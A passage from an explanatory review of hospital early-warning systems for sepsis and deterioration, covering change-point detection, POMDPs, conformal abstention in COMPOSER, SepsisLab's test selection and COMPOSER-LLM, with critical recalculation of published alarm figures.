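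Treatment also breaks the assumption that a change persists until the alarm, and it can make a correct alarm look false. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* suggests that predicting the need for an intervention may be more useful than predicting a bad outcome that the intervention then prevents.

Shiryaev's update also assumes that readings are independent given the time of onset. If a badly fitting cuff produces six low blood pressures, the update counts them as six separate pieces of evidence, and a posterior of 0.92 is far too high. For correlated readings, Shiryaev's rule is provably close to optimal as the allowed false-alarm probability approaches zero, provided the posterior accounts for the correlation. But this result is little help to hospitals, because most of their alarms are false.

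The theory also assumes that readings follow a regular schedule, but staff often take extra ones because they are worried. Their other decisions are informative too. *Learning from Clinical Judgments* (2017) uses when doctors transferred ward patients to intensive care or discharged them as evidence about when those patients deteriorated or stabilized.

More frequent readings don't solve the problem unless the alarm rule also changes. *Exploring the Relationship* cites a sevenfold rise in false alarms when a hospital replaced periodic checks with continuous monitoring. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* found that continuous scoring could detect deterioration earlier at the same sensitivity, but with a much lower PPV. Checking a fixed limit every minute creates many more chances for a false alarm. CUSUM largely avoids this by requiring abnormal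 readings to accumulate. This fits the argument in *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* that alarms should account for how long vital signs stay abnormal.

### Learning when to decide

Machine learning researchers have tried to avoid specifying how readings behave before and after onset. In early classification of time series, software learns from past cases both what to predict and when to commit to a prediction. According to the survey *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), the usual objective is to minimize the sum of a penalty for a wrong answer and a penalty that depends on when the answer comes.

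In *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020), the software estimates at each step the expected loss from deciding now and from waiting until each later step, and it decides only if deciding now has the lowest expected loss. Later versions are closer to hospital practice. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) lets the system change its decision with a penalty, as when a hospital withdraws an alarm, and *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* (2022) handles data streams with no fixed end. Other methods, which *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) reviews, train one neural network both to predict and to decide when to stop.

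*CAND* (2025) detects deterioration from vital signs alone. When it had to wait for half of each patient's readings, its accuracy rose from 58% to 68%, but its earliness score fell from 43 to 21. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the delay does.

Results on the field's standard benchmarks deserve some suspicion. The 2024 survey cites a finding that 71% of the reference datasets had each series rescaled by its own mean and spread. Calculating these requires the complete series, so the rescaled data gives the software information about the future that a live system would not have.

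### Partially observed decision processes

Shiryaev's problem is a simple case of a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the patient's true state is hidden, readings give imperfect evidence about it, and each action has a penalty. A POMDP can include several stages of illness instead of two and allow treatment to change the patient's state, so it can avoid some of the assumptions that don't hold for hospital data.

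Cooper and Meyn note that exact solutions are practical only for very simple models. They use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run penalty of each action from experience, with CUSUM totals as input instead of the full history. In simulations, the resulting rule performed close to the best rule of its type, but they did not test it on patients.

Liu, Khojandi and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine Learning–Enabled Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework*, used patient data from bedside monitors. A conventional model first classifies the recent readings, and the POMDP then treats its output as an imperfect observation of whether the patient is developing sepsis. The best policy is again a threshold. It reduced false alarms by up to 28% compared with machine learning alone. At the example hospital, a 28% cut would reduce false alarms from 98 to about 71 and raise the PPV from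 14% to 18%. That is a useful gain, but the 28% figure comes from the most favorable comparison.

The policy also depends on how sure the designers are of their model. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, 2020) studied when to move ward patients to intensive care before they deteriorate. The best policy there is to transfer every patient above a severity threshold if beds are available, and allowing for errors in the model's estimates lowers that threshold. More recently, *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) used a POMDP to choose drug doses, and *DECIDE-Lab* used one to choose laboratory tests.

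### TEW3S and the eight-hour window

TEW3S (Timely Early Warning System for Septic Shock) handles timing more simply. It makes hourly predictions for intensive-care patients, and its developers counted an alarm as true only if it came in the eight hours before shock began. They tried many combinations of model, prediction window and training data, kept 31 that met their targets for timely alarms, and combined their predictions by voting.

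On held-out records from a Boston hospital, TEW3S gave a timely alarm for 94% of shocks, with four false alarms for every true one. But only 75% of shocks had an alarm at least two hours ahead, and only 49% had one before clinicians had started giving fluids and vasopressors together.

The window accounts for delay only crudely. An alarm five minutes before shock earns the same credit as one seven hours before, and an alarm nine hours before counts as false. The PhysioNet utility score, from a public sepsis competition, instead varies the credit hour by hour.

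The developers found that 95% of false alarms came within three hours of fluids, vasopressors or mechanical ventilation, and suggest that treatment had prevented many of the predicted shocks. This is plausible for some patients, but these treatments are common in intensive care, so the figure means little without knowing how often hours with no alarm were also within three hours of treatment.

There are two stronger reasons to expect worse results elsewhere. Septic shock occurred in 37% of the stays, far more than on any ordinary ward. The developers also filled gaps in vital signs by drawing a straight line between the readings before and after, which a live system couldn't do because the later reading wouldn't exist yet.

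### Carrying a memory from hour to hour

The newest clinical results come from language models. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents ICUGuardian, which reassesses a patient every hour and keeps a record of the illness, the treatments and its own earlier alerts. It doesn't calculate the harm caused by delay, but it withholds repeat alerts for a continuing problem unless the problem gets worse or returns, which a rule applied afresh each hour cannot do.

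Yang and colleagues replayed 100 intensive-care stays hour by hour, without showing later data to ICUGuardian, a language-model system. It anticipated 78.7% of 61 major treatments, such as starting vasopressors or a ventilator, with 271 alerts. The same language model with only basic note-taking anticipated 41.0% with 876 alerts. Removing the planning, the patient-state updates or the control of repeat alerts made performance substantially worse, so the memory and the alert control probably explain much of the gain. However, 195 of the 271 alerts had no matching treatment, and the researchers had selected stays with many events.

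Three intensive-care doctors also rated the timing of 46 alerts, without being told which times came from the system. Alerts up to six hours before treatment averaged 3.9 out of 5, while those more than twelve hours ahead averaged 2.7, below the 3 that counted as acceptable. Only five alerts were that early, so the twelve-hour limit is very approximate, but the ratings suggest that an alarm can come too soon to be useful even when the patient later needs the treatment.

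## Declining to score unfamiliar patients: conformal prediction

Waiting for more readings doesn't help if the patient is unlike anyone in the model's training records. Conformal prediction checks for this by comparing a new case with reference cases to decide which predictions, if any, are warranted. If no prediction is warranted, a warning system can abstain and label the case indeterminate.

### Ranking a patient against reference cases

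The comparison needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the less a case resembles the others. It could be the average distance between one patient's vital signs and everyone else's. The software calculates this score, η, for the new patient and for each of *n* reference cases. The p-value is the share of all these cases, counting the new one, that score at least as high as the new one:

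$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \eta_i \ge \eta_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{n + 1}$$

Suppose a hospital has 19 reference patients, and the man recovering from bowel surgery has a nonconformity score of 7.1. If two of the 19 score 7.1 or more, his p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. If none does, it is 1/20, or 0.05, and a system that rejects patients with p-values of 0.05 or less will decline to assess him. With fewer than 19 reference patients, no p-value could be that low.

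If the man comes from the same population as the other 19, each of the twenty is equally likely to be the oddest, so he has a 5% chance of it. The system therefore rejects at most 5% of ordinary patients, however crude the nonconformity score is. (A crude score still makes the check less useful, because truly strange patients won't stand out.)

This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the cases would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that data drifting over time are not. A hospital that changes its laboratory equipment or starts admitting sicker patients can therefore lose the guarantee.

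### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction more often tests possible outcomes. The software calculates one p-value for the patient surviving and another for the patient dying, then keeps every outcome whose p-value exceeds the chosen error rate. If the data are exchangeable and the error rate is 5%, the resulting set contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time, a property called coverage.

*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that predicts death among intensive-care patients with sepsis. The researchers trained a model on 13,397 patients and kept another 3,349 as reference cases. In one example, the p-value is 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. At 85% confidence, the prediction set contains only survival. At 95%, it contains both outcomes, so the system leaves the case to a clinician.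 At 60%, it contains neither, which usually means the patient differs from the training data.

With a target error rate of 10%, the system was wrong for 10.5% of 4,187 held-out patients and 11.8% of 10,362 patients in other hospitals' records. The error rate stayed near the target in the other hospitals mainly because the system referred more cases to clinicians there, 38.6% against 29.4%. Referred cases never count as errors, because their prediction sets contain both outcomes. Among the remaining cases, whose predictions staff would act on, the error rate was 14.8% for the held-out patients and 19.2% for those in other hospitals. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops a way to recalibrate for cases selected like this.

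Coverage is also an average over all patients. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026), which predicts length of hospital stay, the standard method had a coverage target of 95% but reached only 81.7% in the hardest fifth of cases.

### How COMPOSER decides whether to give a score

COMPOSER uses p-values to determine whether to assess a patient at all. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed it to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead, with a new prediction every hour (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

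It begins by discounting old measurements. If a value is δ hours old, COMPOSER multiplies it by

$$f(\delta) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha^2 \delta / 24}}\right)$$

where training adjusts α separately for each input. At the starting value of α = 1, a reading taken six hours ago keeps 88% of its size and one taken a day ago keeps 54%. The inputs are standardized so that zero is the average, which means that an old abnormal reading gradually fades to an average one. This is more sensible than carrying the man's pressure of 118 forward unchanged, but it still gives the network one number with no interval. The researchers wanted COMPOSER to account for the age of measurements without learning one hospital's measurement habits.

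An encoder, which is a small neural network, then condenses the inputs into 40 numbers. COMPOSER compares these with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic hours and one of non-septic hours. The nonconformity score is

$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\, \lVert H_j \rVert}$$

where *H* is the list of 40 numbers for one patient at one hour. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0.

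Cosine similarity doesn't depend on size, so COMPOSER would score a patient whose 40 numbers were all ten times larger than an ordinary patient's as equally typical. The check can therefore miss extreme readings unless the encoder turns them into a different pattern.

For each hour, COMPOSER computes one p-value against the septic set and another against the non-septic set. (It leaves the new case out of the count, which hardly matters when the sets are large.) If both p-values are at or below 0.05, COMPOSER labels the hour indeterminate and gives no score. Otherwise, a second small network calculates the risk. A patient with p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 gets a score because he resembles at least one of the reference groups.

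### Results in two health systems

Shashikumar and colleagues used data on 515,720 patients in intensive care and emergency departments at two American health systems, UC San Diego Health and Emory. They trained COMPOSER on San Diego patients, then tested it on other San Diego patients, including a later group, and on patients at Emory. The AUC was between 0.925 and 0.953 in every test.

In Emory's intensive-care units, the reported rates were 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour for COMPOSER and 0.296 for a plain neural network. A full 20-bed unit has 480 patient-hours a day, so these rates mean about 21 and 142 false alarms a day. In San Diego's intensive-care units, the rates were 0.029 for COMPOSER and 0.132 for a commercial model from Epic, a supplier of electronic records, or about 14 and 63 false alarms a day in a unit of that size.

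COMPOSER declined to score non-septic hours about twice as often as septic ones:

| Setting | Non-septic hours rejected | Septic hours rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

In the median cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients had every septic hour rejected, which is reassuring. But a patient with five indeterminate hours followed by one score counts as assessed, so the figure doesn't measure how much abstaining delayed alarms. San Diego later deployed COMPOSER in two emergency departments, and Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on patients there in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.

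### Recounting the false alarms

Some of the published figures for Emory's intensive-care units are hard to reconcile. The results cover 1,884,383 hourly predictions, of which 56,637 were for septic hours. These counts and the published accuracy allow a recalculation, assuming 80% sensitivity for the plain network:

| | COMPOSER | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.7% | 67.0% |
| PPV, reported | 24.3% | 23.0% |
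| PPV, recalculated | 21% | 7% |
| False alarms per patient-hour, reported | 0.043 | 0.296 |
| False alarms per patient-hour, recalculated | 0.090 | 0.320 |

The plain network can't have had an hourly PPV of 23.0%, because with a specificity of 67.0% its PPV would have been under 9% even with perfect sensitivity. In Emory's emergency departments, by contrast, COMPOSER's reported PPV of 13.4% is half the 27% that the same calculation gives. Shashikumar and colleagues label the PPVs as hourly, but they must have counted alarms in some other way, which the main text doesn't explain.

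The researchers also seem to have counted the two models' alarms differently. When calculating AUC, they silenced each model for six hours after an alarm, which would limit it to roughly 0.17 alarms per patient-hour. The plain network's rate of 0.296 must therefore include alarms that silencing would have removed. COMPOSER's rate of 0.043 is less than half of what its specificity implies, as if silencing had been applied. If both models' false alarms are counted every hour, COMPOSER's advantage falls from the reported 85.5% to about 72%, or 43 false alarms a day in a 20-bed unit against the plain network's 154.

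Part of the remaining improvement may come from the alarm threshold. The researchers set the thresholds in San Diego, and the plain network's was probably much too low for Emory. If the scores of septic and non-septic hours followed bell curves of equal width, a model with the plain network's AUC of 0.910 could reach about 86% specificity at COMPOSER's sensitivity. COMPOSER would then have about a third fewer false alarms than the plain network. This rough estimate suggests that adjusting one threshold at the new hospital might have achieved much of the improvement.

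The reported sensitivity may also be too high. Shashikumar and colleagues report more than 6 million predictions, but the cohorts in their results table add up to 4.9 million. The difference, about a fifth, is close to the share that COMPOSER rejected as indeterminate, so the table probably leaves those hours out. Counting rejected septic hours as missed would lower the hourly sensitivity in Emory's intensive-care units from 79% to about 69%. Most patients had many septic hours, though, and COMPOSER still raised at least one alarm for 91% of septic patients there.

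COMPOSER probably produced fewer false alarms than the plain network, but the reduction was smaller than reported. The comparison doesn't show how much of it came from abstaining, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's discounting of old measurements. Running COMPOSER with the rejection step switched off would have separated the two effects.

### The price of tuning

The usual 5% guarantee doesn't apply to COMPOSER because new patients aren't exchangeable with its reference cases, which the researchers didn't choose at random. They tried different limits on missing data and prediction error, then kept the limits that gave the best F2 score, which weights sensitivity more heavily than PPV.

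If new hours were exchangeable with the reference hours of the same type, COMPOSER would reject at most about 5% of them. It rejected between 6.5% and 27.8%, including hours from patients at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The 0.05 is therefore only a filter setting and does not guarantee a 5% limit on rejections. The filter may still be useful, but a hospital can find out how many septic patients the filter rejects only by testing it on local records.

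Designers can tune a system and still keep its guarantee if they use more data. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, did this for alarms about ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Their system keeps an alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. They wanted 95% confidence that no more than 5% of suppressed alarms were genuine.

A single policy can be certified if it suppresses 59 reference alarms and none is genuine. But Syed and Yasaei tried 885 policies, so one could easily look safe by luck. To correct for this, they divided the allowed 5% chance of a mistake by 885, which means each policy must suppress 191 alarms with none genuine. When they selected policies on one part of the data and tested them on another, they could certify a policy in only 1 of 15 runs. This rose to 8 runs when they first used separate data to choose a smaller list of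 candidates.

On the benchmark's official test set, a simpler version with 59 candidates suppressed 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones. The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but the recordings averaged 2.2 alarms each.

### Many hours from one patient

Correlated readings are a problem for COMPOSER, as they are for Shiryaev's rule. Fifty hours from one patient are much weaker evidence about what is typical than one hour from each of fifty patients. A system that checks hourly and wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary hours will also reject an ordinary patient about five times, on average, in a four-day stay.

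One remedy is to draw a single observation from each patient. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) repeats the draw many times and averages the p-values, which uses more of the data but weakens the guarantee from 95% to 90%. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) uses all the observations and keeps the full average guarantee if a patient's repeated measurements are independent draws from the same distribution. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) still makes that assumption, which is false for a patient whose blood pressure is steadily falling.

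Treating the whole stay as one case is more realistic. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) does this for people whose brain scans and other measurements come at irregular visits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies the idea to robots, using complete successful runs to set a time-varying alarm threshold that guarantees a limit on the share of successful runs with any false alarm. A hospital could calibrate on complete stays of patients who never deteriorated, and so limit the share of such patients who ever set off an alarm. This guarantee is more useful to staff than one about single hours, but it would probably require a higher threshold and so delay some true alarms.

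*COINS* (2026) takes a related approach to predictions made in stages. It scores each stage separately and assumes exchangeability only between whole cases. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) addresses data that keep accumulating. Its guarantee holds on average whenever the analyst decides to look, whereas the usual guarantee assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

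### A conformal model for ordinary wards

COMPOSER wasn't tested on general wards. In *Time-Series Deep Learning and Conformal Prediction for Improved Sepsis Diagnosis*, Dalal, Khaleghi Ardabili and Bonavia (2024) adapted COMPOSER's method for patients outside intensive care. They trained a recurrent neural network on 83,813 patients from a Boston hospital to predict sepsis 6, 12 or 24 hours ahead. The network uses blood tests, age and sex, because the database has no vital signs for ward patients. The falling blood pressure of the man on the ward therefore wouldn't affect his score.

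On held-out Boston patients, the AUC was 0.997 six hours before sepsis and 0.956 a day before. Sensitivity fell much more, from 83% to 32%. These results also exclude many of the hardest patients to assess, because the researchers left out anyone without most of the main groups of blood tests six hours before onset. This removed 48% of the septic patients who otherwise qualified.

Abstaining made little difference in Boston, where the false-alarm rate fell by less than 1%. It had a larger effect in eICU, a database from more than 200 American hospitals, where the system labeled about 16% of patients indeterminate. Six hours before sepsis, it had 57% fewer false alarms and 20% fewer missed cases there. Declining to score a random 16% of patients would have cut both by about 16%. Abstaining was therefore good at removing false alarms, but most of the fall in missed cases may only mean that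 the system no longer scored those patients.

The eICU test is also weak evidence about wards, because the database covers intensive care. The eICU sepsis labels came from the wording of recorded diagnoses, whereas the Boston labels followed Sepsis-3.

Dalal and colleagues are also unclear about which patients the reference sets contained. In one place, they write that they chose cases by missing data and prediction error to get the best F2 score, as for COMPOSER. In another, they describe collecting cases that the model got badly wrong and keeping those with more than 20% of their data missing. Reference sets built the second way would make the system accept patients who resemble the cases it got badly wrong, which is the opposite of what the check is for.

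### New hospitals and changing patients

Even a correctly calibrated system can lose its guarantee under distribution shift, when the patients or data it is used on differ from those it was built on. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, using predictions of death at 82 American hospitals. They picked the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals, then calibrated separately for patients with and without it. They used different data for picking the measurement and for calibrating, so that the guarantee would hold for each group as long as the population stayed the same.

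When the test patients were pooled, the method reduced the largest error in coverage by a median of 1.9 percentage points across all tests. When the 82 hospitals were evaluated separately, the gain shrank for all three prediction models, and for one of them the method made coverage worse. Pooling can hide errors because they cancel out. If the target is 90%, for example, coverage of 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size gives a pooled figure of exactly 90%. A hospital buying such a system should therefore ask for results from individual hospitals, preferably its own.

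Online conformal methods adjust to shift by using outcomes as they arrive. *Sepsyn-OLCP* (Zhou, Beyah and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to early sepsis prediction, and *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) combines a target's own past outcomes with current data from others followed over the same period. According to the survey *Conformal Prediction* (2024), the worst-case guarantees for online methods usually concern coverage averaged over time. A system could therefore reach 95% coverage over a hundred days while being wrong throughout a five-day influenza outbreak. Sepsis outcomes also arrive late, and treatment can hide them, so the system may adjust late or incorrectly.

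*WATCH* (2025) instead monitors the stream of cases for signs that a model no longer fits. If nothing has changed, conformal p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A long run of low values is evidence of a shift, and the method accumulates this evidence much as CUSUM accumulates abnormal readings. It adapts to mild changes in the mix of patients and raises an alarm for harmful ones, while limiting false alarms. The method can warn a hospital that its model needs attention, but only after enough unusual patients have arrived.

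## Resolving an uncertain case with a new test or the clinical notes

When COMPOSER labels a patient indeterminate, a nurse still has to decide what to do. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest, but didn't test, sorting indeterminate cases by risk and by how much data is missing, then assigning an action to each group, such as ordering more blood tests.

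If software withholds a prediction without an instruction on what to do next, staff may take this as an all-clear. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed more diagnoses and undertreated more patients when software withheld a prediction than when they had no software, contrary to the usual assumption that they behave the same way in both cases. Perhaps some read the missing prediction as "nothing to diagnose". Clinicians with experience of AI didn't show this effect, so training may prevent it.

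### How SepsisLab chooses a test

*SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. When a prediction is uncertain, the system recommends the blood test most likely to resolve the uncertainty. It is designed for the first hours in hospital, when staff have vital signs but few laboratory results.

One neural network estimates each missing value as a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation *s*. A second network calculates the risk, using the means to fill the gaps. SepsisLab then works out how steeply the risk changes with each missing value. If *g* is that slope and ρ is the correlation between two missing values, the variance that the gaps add to the risk is approximately

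$$U = \sum_i g_i^2 s_i^2 + \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} g_i g_j\, \rho_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

A gap therefore matters only if the value is both uncertain and influential. SepsisLab gives each test the part of this sum that involves it,

$$U_i = g_i^2 s_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} g_i g_j\, \rho_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

and recommends the test with the largest *U*ᵢ.

Suppose a patient has no result for lactate or creatinine, a marker of kidney function. A lactate one standard deviation above its estimate would raise the predicted risk by 10 percentage points, a creatinine one standard deviation above its estimate would raise it by 6, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. The total variance in the predicted risk is then 0.0196, which is a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Lactate contributes 0.0130 of that variance and creatinine 0.0066, so SepsisLab recommends measuring lactate.

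The score undervalues lactate here because a lactate result would also improve the estimate of creatinine. Under the same normal distributions, the lactate result would remove 0.0169 of the variance. The ranking doesn't change in this example, but a test with no direct effect on the risk always scores zero, even if its result would greatly improve the estimate of another test that has a direct effect.

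The formula also treats the network as linear over the plausible range of each missing value. Neural networks are often strongly nonlinear, so Yin and colleagues penalize the largest departures from linearity during training. The calculation is then faster than sampling many possible results.

### How well it chose

The researchers hid all the laboratory results in three sets of hospital records, then let each method reveal a small share. The table gives the AUC.

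| Records | Patients | Random tests, 8% revealed | SepsisLab, 2% revealed | SepsisLab, 8% revealed | All recorded results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, Boston | 21,686 | 0.785 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 6,560 | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.849 |
| Ohio State | 85,181 | 0.811 | 0.823 | 0.929 | 0.934 |

SepsisLab did better with 2% of the results than random choice did with 8%. Its closest competitor, which used the same formula but smoothed the network differently, came within 0.02 of SepsisLab at 8%. The study did not compare SepsisLab's choices with those of doctors, who don't order tests at random.

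A more serious problem is that when SepsisLab picked a test that nobody had run at that hour, the researchers substituted an estimate based on the patient's other data. Lactate was missing from 88% to 90% of the sets of measurements, so many of the lactate "results" were probably estimates. A real test is useful largely because it can contradict what everyone expected, which an estimate can't do.

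In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), six clinicians tried a prototype that let them pick a missing test and see how far the result might narrow the interval. They ignored their hospital's existing sepsis alert, which one of them said ran three to four hours behind human diagnosis. All six welcomed the prototype's test recommendations, and one replied, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." This is weak evidence of how clinicians would act in a busy department, because only six took part and they were looking at old records.

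### What a lactate result is worth

Narrowing the interval is useful only if it could change what staff do. At four in the morning, the man recovering from bowel surgery has a 6% risk, with an interval from 2% to 35%, and under the quantile rule staff would wait. Suppose lactate is raised in 80% of patients like him who are deteriorating and 10% of those who aren't. These figures are invented and probably optimistic. With them, a raised result would increase his risk to 34%, enough for an alarm, and a normal result would reduce it to 1.4%, enough for an all-clear.

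With the same costs as before (1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed case and 3.3 for each hour that a deteriorating patient waits), the expected losses are:

| Choice | False alarm | Missed case | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm now | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| All-clear now | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Test, result in 45 minutes | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Test, result in 2 hours | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
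| Test, result in 3 hours | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

If the result arrives in 45 minutes, the test saves the equivalent of 0.27 false alarms compared with an immediate all-clear. If a false alarm takes up half an hour of work, that saving equals eight minutes of staff time, so the test is worth doing if drawing and processing the blood takes less than that. With a two-hour wait, the limit drops to two minutes, and with a three-hour wait, testing is worse than giving the all-clear immediately.

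SepsisLab's score doesn't include this calculation. For a patient whose risk is already 50%, the same lactate test would move it to 89% or 18%. Both are above the break-even point of 9%, so staff should respond either way, and the result has no value for the alarm decision, though it may still guide treatment. Yet the test would remove nearly ten times as much variance as in the man's case. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) weighs each test's expected information against its Medicare price, but expected information, like variance, can be high even when the test can't change the decision.

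### Learning from tests that doctors chose to order

Software that learns from old records can also misjudge which tests are useful, because it may mistake information from the doctor's decision to order a test for information from the test's result.

*Deconfounded Bellman Planning for Budgeted Active Feature Acquisition* (Wang, 2026) corrects for this by comparing a patient's risk after a test with the average risk of similar patients who had the test. Suppose a patient's risk is 10% before a test, similar patients who had the test average 20%, and this patient's result raises the risk to 30%. Wang's method credits the test only with the change from 20% to 30%. In simulated records where doctors ordered useless tests mostly for sicker patients, three existing methods chose useless tests 16% to 59% of the time, while Wang's method never chose them.

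Wang also replayed records from 75,482 surgical and intensive-care stays at 77 hospitals. The method cut the volume of blood drawn by 57% to 89% while ranking patients at least as well as competing methods. The tests it chose helped most when the last lactate result was more than six hours old. Running every test raised the AUC for predicting kidney injury after surgery only from 0.824 to 0.830. The replay can't confirm that the correction works in real hospitals, because the records contain only tests that doctors ordered. The uncorrected version scored slightly better on some of those records, as would be expected if scoring on them favors ordering tests.

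### The harm from more testing

*Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* cites estimates that up to half of routine intensive-care tests come back normal. Repeated blood draws can cause anemia and infection, and a false positive can lead to further tests and unnecessary treatment. Doctors also test too little. *Guidelines for the prescription of standard hematology and biochemistry clinical laboratory tests* cites overuse in 20% of cases and underuse in 40%. Software that could cancel tests as well as suggest them might therefore do more good than software that only suggests them.

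A hospital couldn't test every uncertain patient. COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of non-septic hours in intensive care. In a full 20-bed unit, a blood test for each of those hours would mean roughly 120 tests a day.

The new test may be inconclusive too. In *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making*, clinicians judged written cases with results from a rapid sepsis test that sorts patients into three bands. They reported that the result informed their decision in 97% of cases when it fell in the highest band, but in only 69% when it fell in the middle band.

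### COMPOSER-LLM reads the notes

Sometimes the missing information is already in the clinical notes. A fast pulse and low blood pressure can come from bleeding, heart failure or a blood clot in the lungs, and a doctor may have noted the likely cause. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to COMPOSER to use these notes.

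The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, raises an alarm directly if COMPOSER's score is above 0.75 and stays silent if it is below 0.5. Most alarms between those scores had been false, so in that range the language model checks the notes first. It looks for about 50 signs, such as fever, dehydration or a suspicion of bacterial infection. For each sign, the software retrieves the five most relevant passages, the model answers yes or no three times, and the majority answer counts. A formula then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. COMPOSER-LLM raises an alarm if severe sepsis is in the top five and the model found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

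COMPOSER-LLM handles scores near the threshold, but it doesn't help the unfamiliar patients whom COMPOSER labels indeterminate. These patients get no score, so they never reach the language model, and what to do with them remains an open question.

In May and June 2024, the researchers ran the system in silent mode (on live data, with the alarms hidden from staff) in two San Diego emergency departments. Of the 754 patients, 139 had sepsis. The researchers also tried a simpler version that looks only for signs of sepsis and doesn't rank other conditions.

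| | COMPOSER alone | Sepsis signs only | Full COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 25.1% | 36.3% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.0086 |
| False alarms a day, 20 beds | 16 | 10 | 4 |

Results on older records were similar, with 72.1% sensitivity, a PPV of 52.9% and 0.0087 false alarms per patient-hour.

The full version's PPV is probably too high, because the researchers counted true and false alarms by different rules. For a patient with sepsis, an alarm counted as true if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five. For a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If severe sepsis ranked third for a patient without sepsis, the nurse would therefore get an alarm that wasn't counted as false. The simpler version has no ranking, so its rise from 25% to 36% is a more reliable measure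 of what the notes add.

The sensitivity is also overstated, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once. Septic patients whose score never did were not counted as missed.

Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the alarms were useful. But for scores between 0.5 and 0.75, COMPOSER-LLM raises an alarm only if the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection in the patient's notes, so the result partly reflects how the system selects alarms. Each of the other 19 patients must have had a score above 0.75 or notes that the model misread.

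Language models can misread clinical notes. In *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, Shashikumar and Nemati show an answer in which Mixtral 8x7B, the model in the main study, stated that a patient had neither low blood pressure nor a fast pulse, then cited both as evidence of organ dysfunction. Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model, had almost the same overall accuracy in the simpler version at about a fifth of the hourly computing cost. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well read notes better. Still, in *Cultryx*, GPT-5 reached only 71.6% sensitivity when it applied a clinical framework for deciding who needs a blood culture, compared with 95.7% for physicians.

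### The live switch

The same two departments later replaced COMPOSER with COMPOSER-LLM in live use. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares alerts before and after the change. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts before the change and 18–22% after it. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this difference could be due to chance.

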